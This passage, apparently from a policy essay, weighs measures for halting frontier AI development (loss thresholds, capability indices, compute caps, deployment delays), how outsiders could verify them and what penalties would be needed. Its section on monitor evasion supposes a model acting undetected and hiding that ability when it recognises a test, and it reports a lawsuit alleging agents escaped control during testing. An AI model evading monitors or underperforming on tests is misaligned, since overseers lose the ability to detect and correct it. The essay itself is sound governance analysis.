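The first limit would have caught the jump from GPT-4o to o3. But the index combines harmless and dangerous skills, and its points, like IQ points, have no fixed meaning, so we can't assume that a rise from 140 to 150 adds as much danger as a rise from 130 to 140. Anthropic and OpenAI could still use the same benchmarks on both companies' models, and outsiders could check the scores of any released model.

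The ability to evade monitoring is closer to what people fear. If a model can act undetected, its developer may not learn that it needs to halt. Test results depend on which monitors a developer uses, so developers would have to test against a shared set. A model that recognised the test might also hide this ability in particular.

The speed-up of research is the most important of the three if the main danger is AI improving itself without human oversight, but it is also the hardest to measure. Even with deep access to Anthropic's data, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to read it. METR's evaluators are also struggling with the tests they can run from outside. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that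 these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests more concrete quantities, including the share of research that AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The share of research still depends on what counts as AI's work. If a person has an idea and a model writes and runs all the code, a company could report that AI did nearly everything or that it only assisted.

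### Limiting computing power or adding delays

Stein-Perlman prefers compute caps, which limit how much computing power developers may use. His second choice is a required delay before deployment. He argues that restricting only the most capable models is a poor way to slow AI, because research continues and a competitor might steal the results. He also doubts that anyone will soon know how to prove that restarting is safe.

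One advantage of a compute cap is that inspectors can check it without trusting a test designed by the company. They can count chips, read electricity meters and compare the results with purchase records. A developer might still hide chips or rent them through another firm, but that is harder than adjusting a test score.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many laws are based on the assumption that better AI comes from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason for longer when they answer. Pretraining has since sped up again, but the warning still applies to a cap on individual training runs. A cap on a company's total computing power would also cover reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and experiments.

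A fixed cap also weakens as algorithms improve. In an example from Anthropic's policy, algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year. At that rate, the same chips would do three times as much useful training after one year and nine times as much after two. Regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to hold effective compute steady. A total cap would probably slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need computing power to test ideas, but nobody knows by how much.

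According to Landymore, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If a company built a new model every eight weeks and each depended on the last, this delay would lengthen the cycle to ten weeks, reducing the pace of development by a fifth. Outsiders could easily verify the delay if they could see the company's logs, though a company could stretch the definition of when a model counts as new. The delay applies equally to safe and dangerous models, and its value depends on what evaluators do during the two weeks.

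| Measure | Comparable between companies? | Can a developer game it? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it track danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Only on shared text, with an adjustment for tokens | Yes, by predicting the test text slightly worse | Yes, with access to the raw model | Partly; it misses reinforcement learning |
| Capability index | Fairly well, on the same benchmarks | Yes, through weak elicitation | Yes, for released models | Partly; it mixes all kinds of skills |
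| Evading monitors | Only with shared monitors | Yes, and the model might too | With deep access | Closely, for loss of control |
| Speed-up of research | Poorly | Yes, by choosing the baseline | Only from inside the company | Closely, for AI that improves itself |
| Total computing power | Yes | With difficulty | Fairly well | Loosely, and less each year |
| Waiting period | Yes | Somewhat | Yes, from logs | No |

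The measures that outsiders can check most easily are the least closely tied to danger. Total computing power is still the best candidate for a hard limit, because rivals would need to check that everyone was keeping to it. Loss would work better as an early warning. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so a company whose raw model crossed an agreed level could be required to complete a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations before training it further. A developer would then gain less from gaming the loss, because later tests of the finished model might still catch the dangerous capability.

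### The number, the verifier and the penalty

Pachocki has not said where the first limit should be. He expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit at 0.72 would stop developers before that range, while one at 0.68 would stop them only after they had gone through it. At the recent rate of progress, developers would take about three months to get from 0.72 to 0.68. He also gives only an example of the milestone that would end the halt, so companies could disagree about whether a new monitoring tool was good enough. Kaplan proposes what to measure but gives no limits for his measures either.

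Neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Kaplan suggests independent testers and evaluators embedded in the companies, and thinks regulatory scrutiny might deter gaming. Verifying a limit on loss would require access to raw models that developers don't normally release, while verifying one on computing power would require access to data centers.

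The companies have not proposed a penalty. Altman presents the discussion of perplexity as a way to carry out the White House accord, which creates no new legal duties and which no Chinese developer signed. The only penalties so far would come after something has gone wrong. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times during testing.

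For the two developers, continuing is worth $2 billion more than halting if the rival halts, and $3 billion more if it doesn't. A fine that was certain to be imposed would have to exceed $3 billion to make halting the better choice in both cases. If regulators caught only half of all breaches, it would have to exceed $6 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below either figure, and the EU's 3% of turnover would reach even $3 billion only for a company with at least $100 billion in annual revenue.
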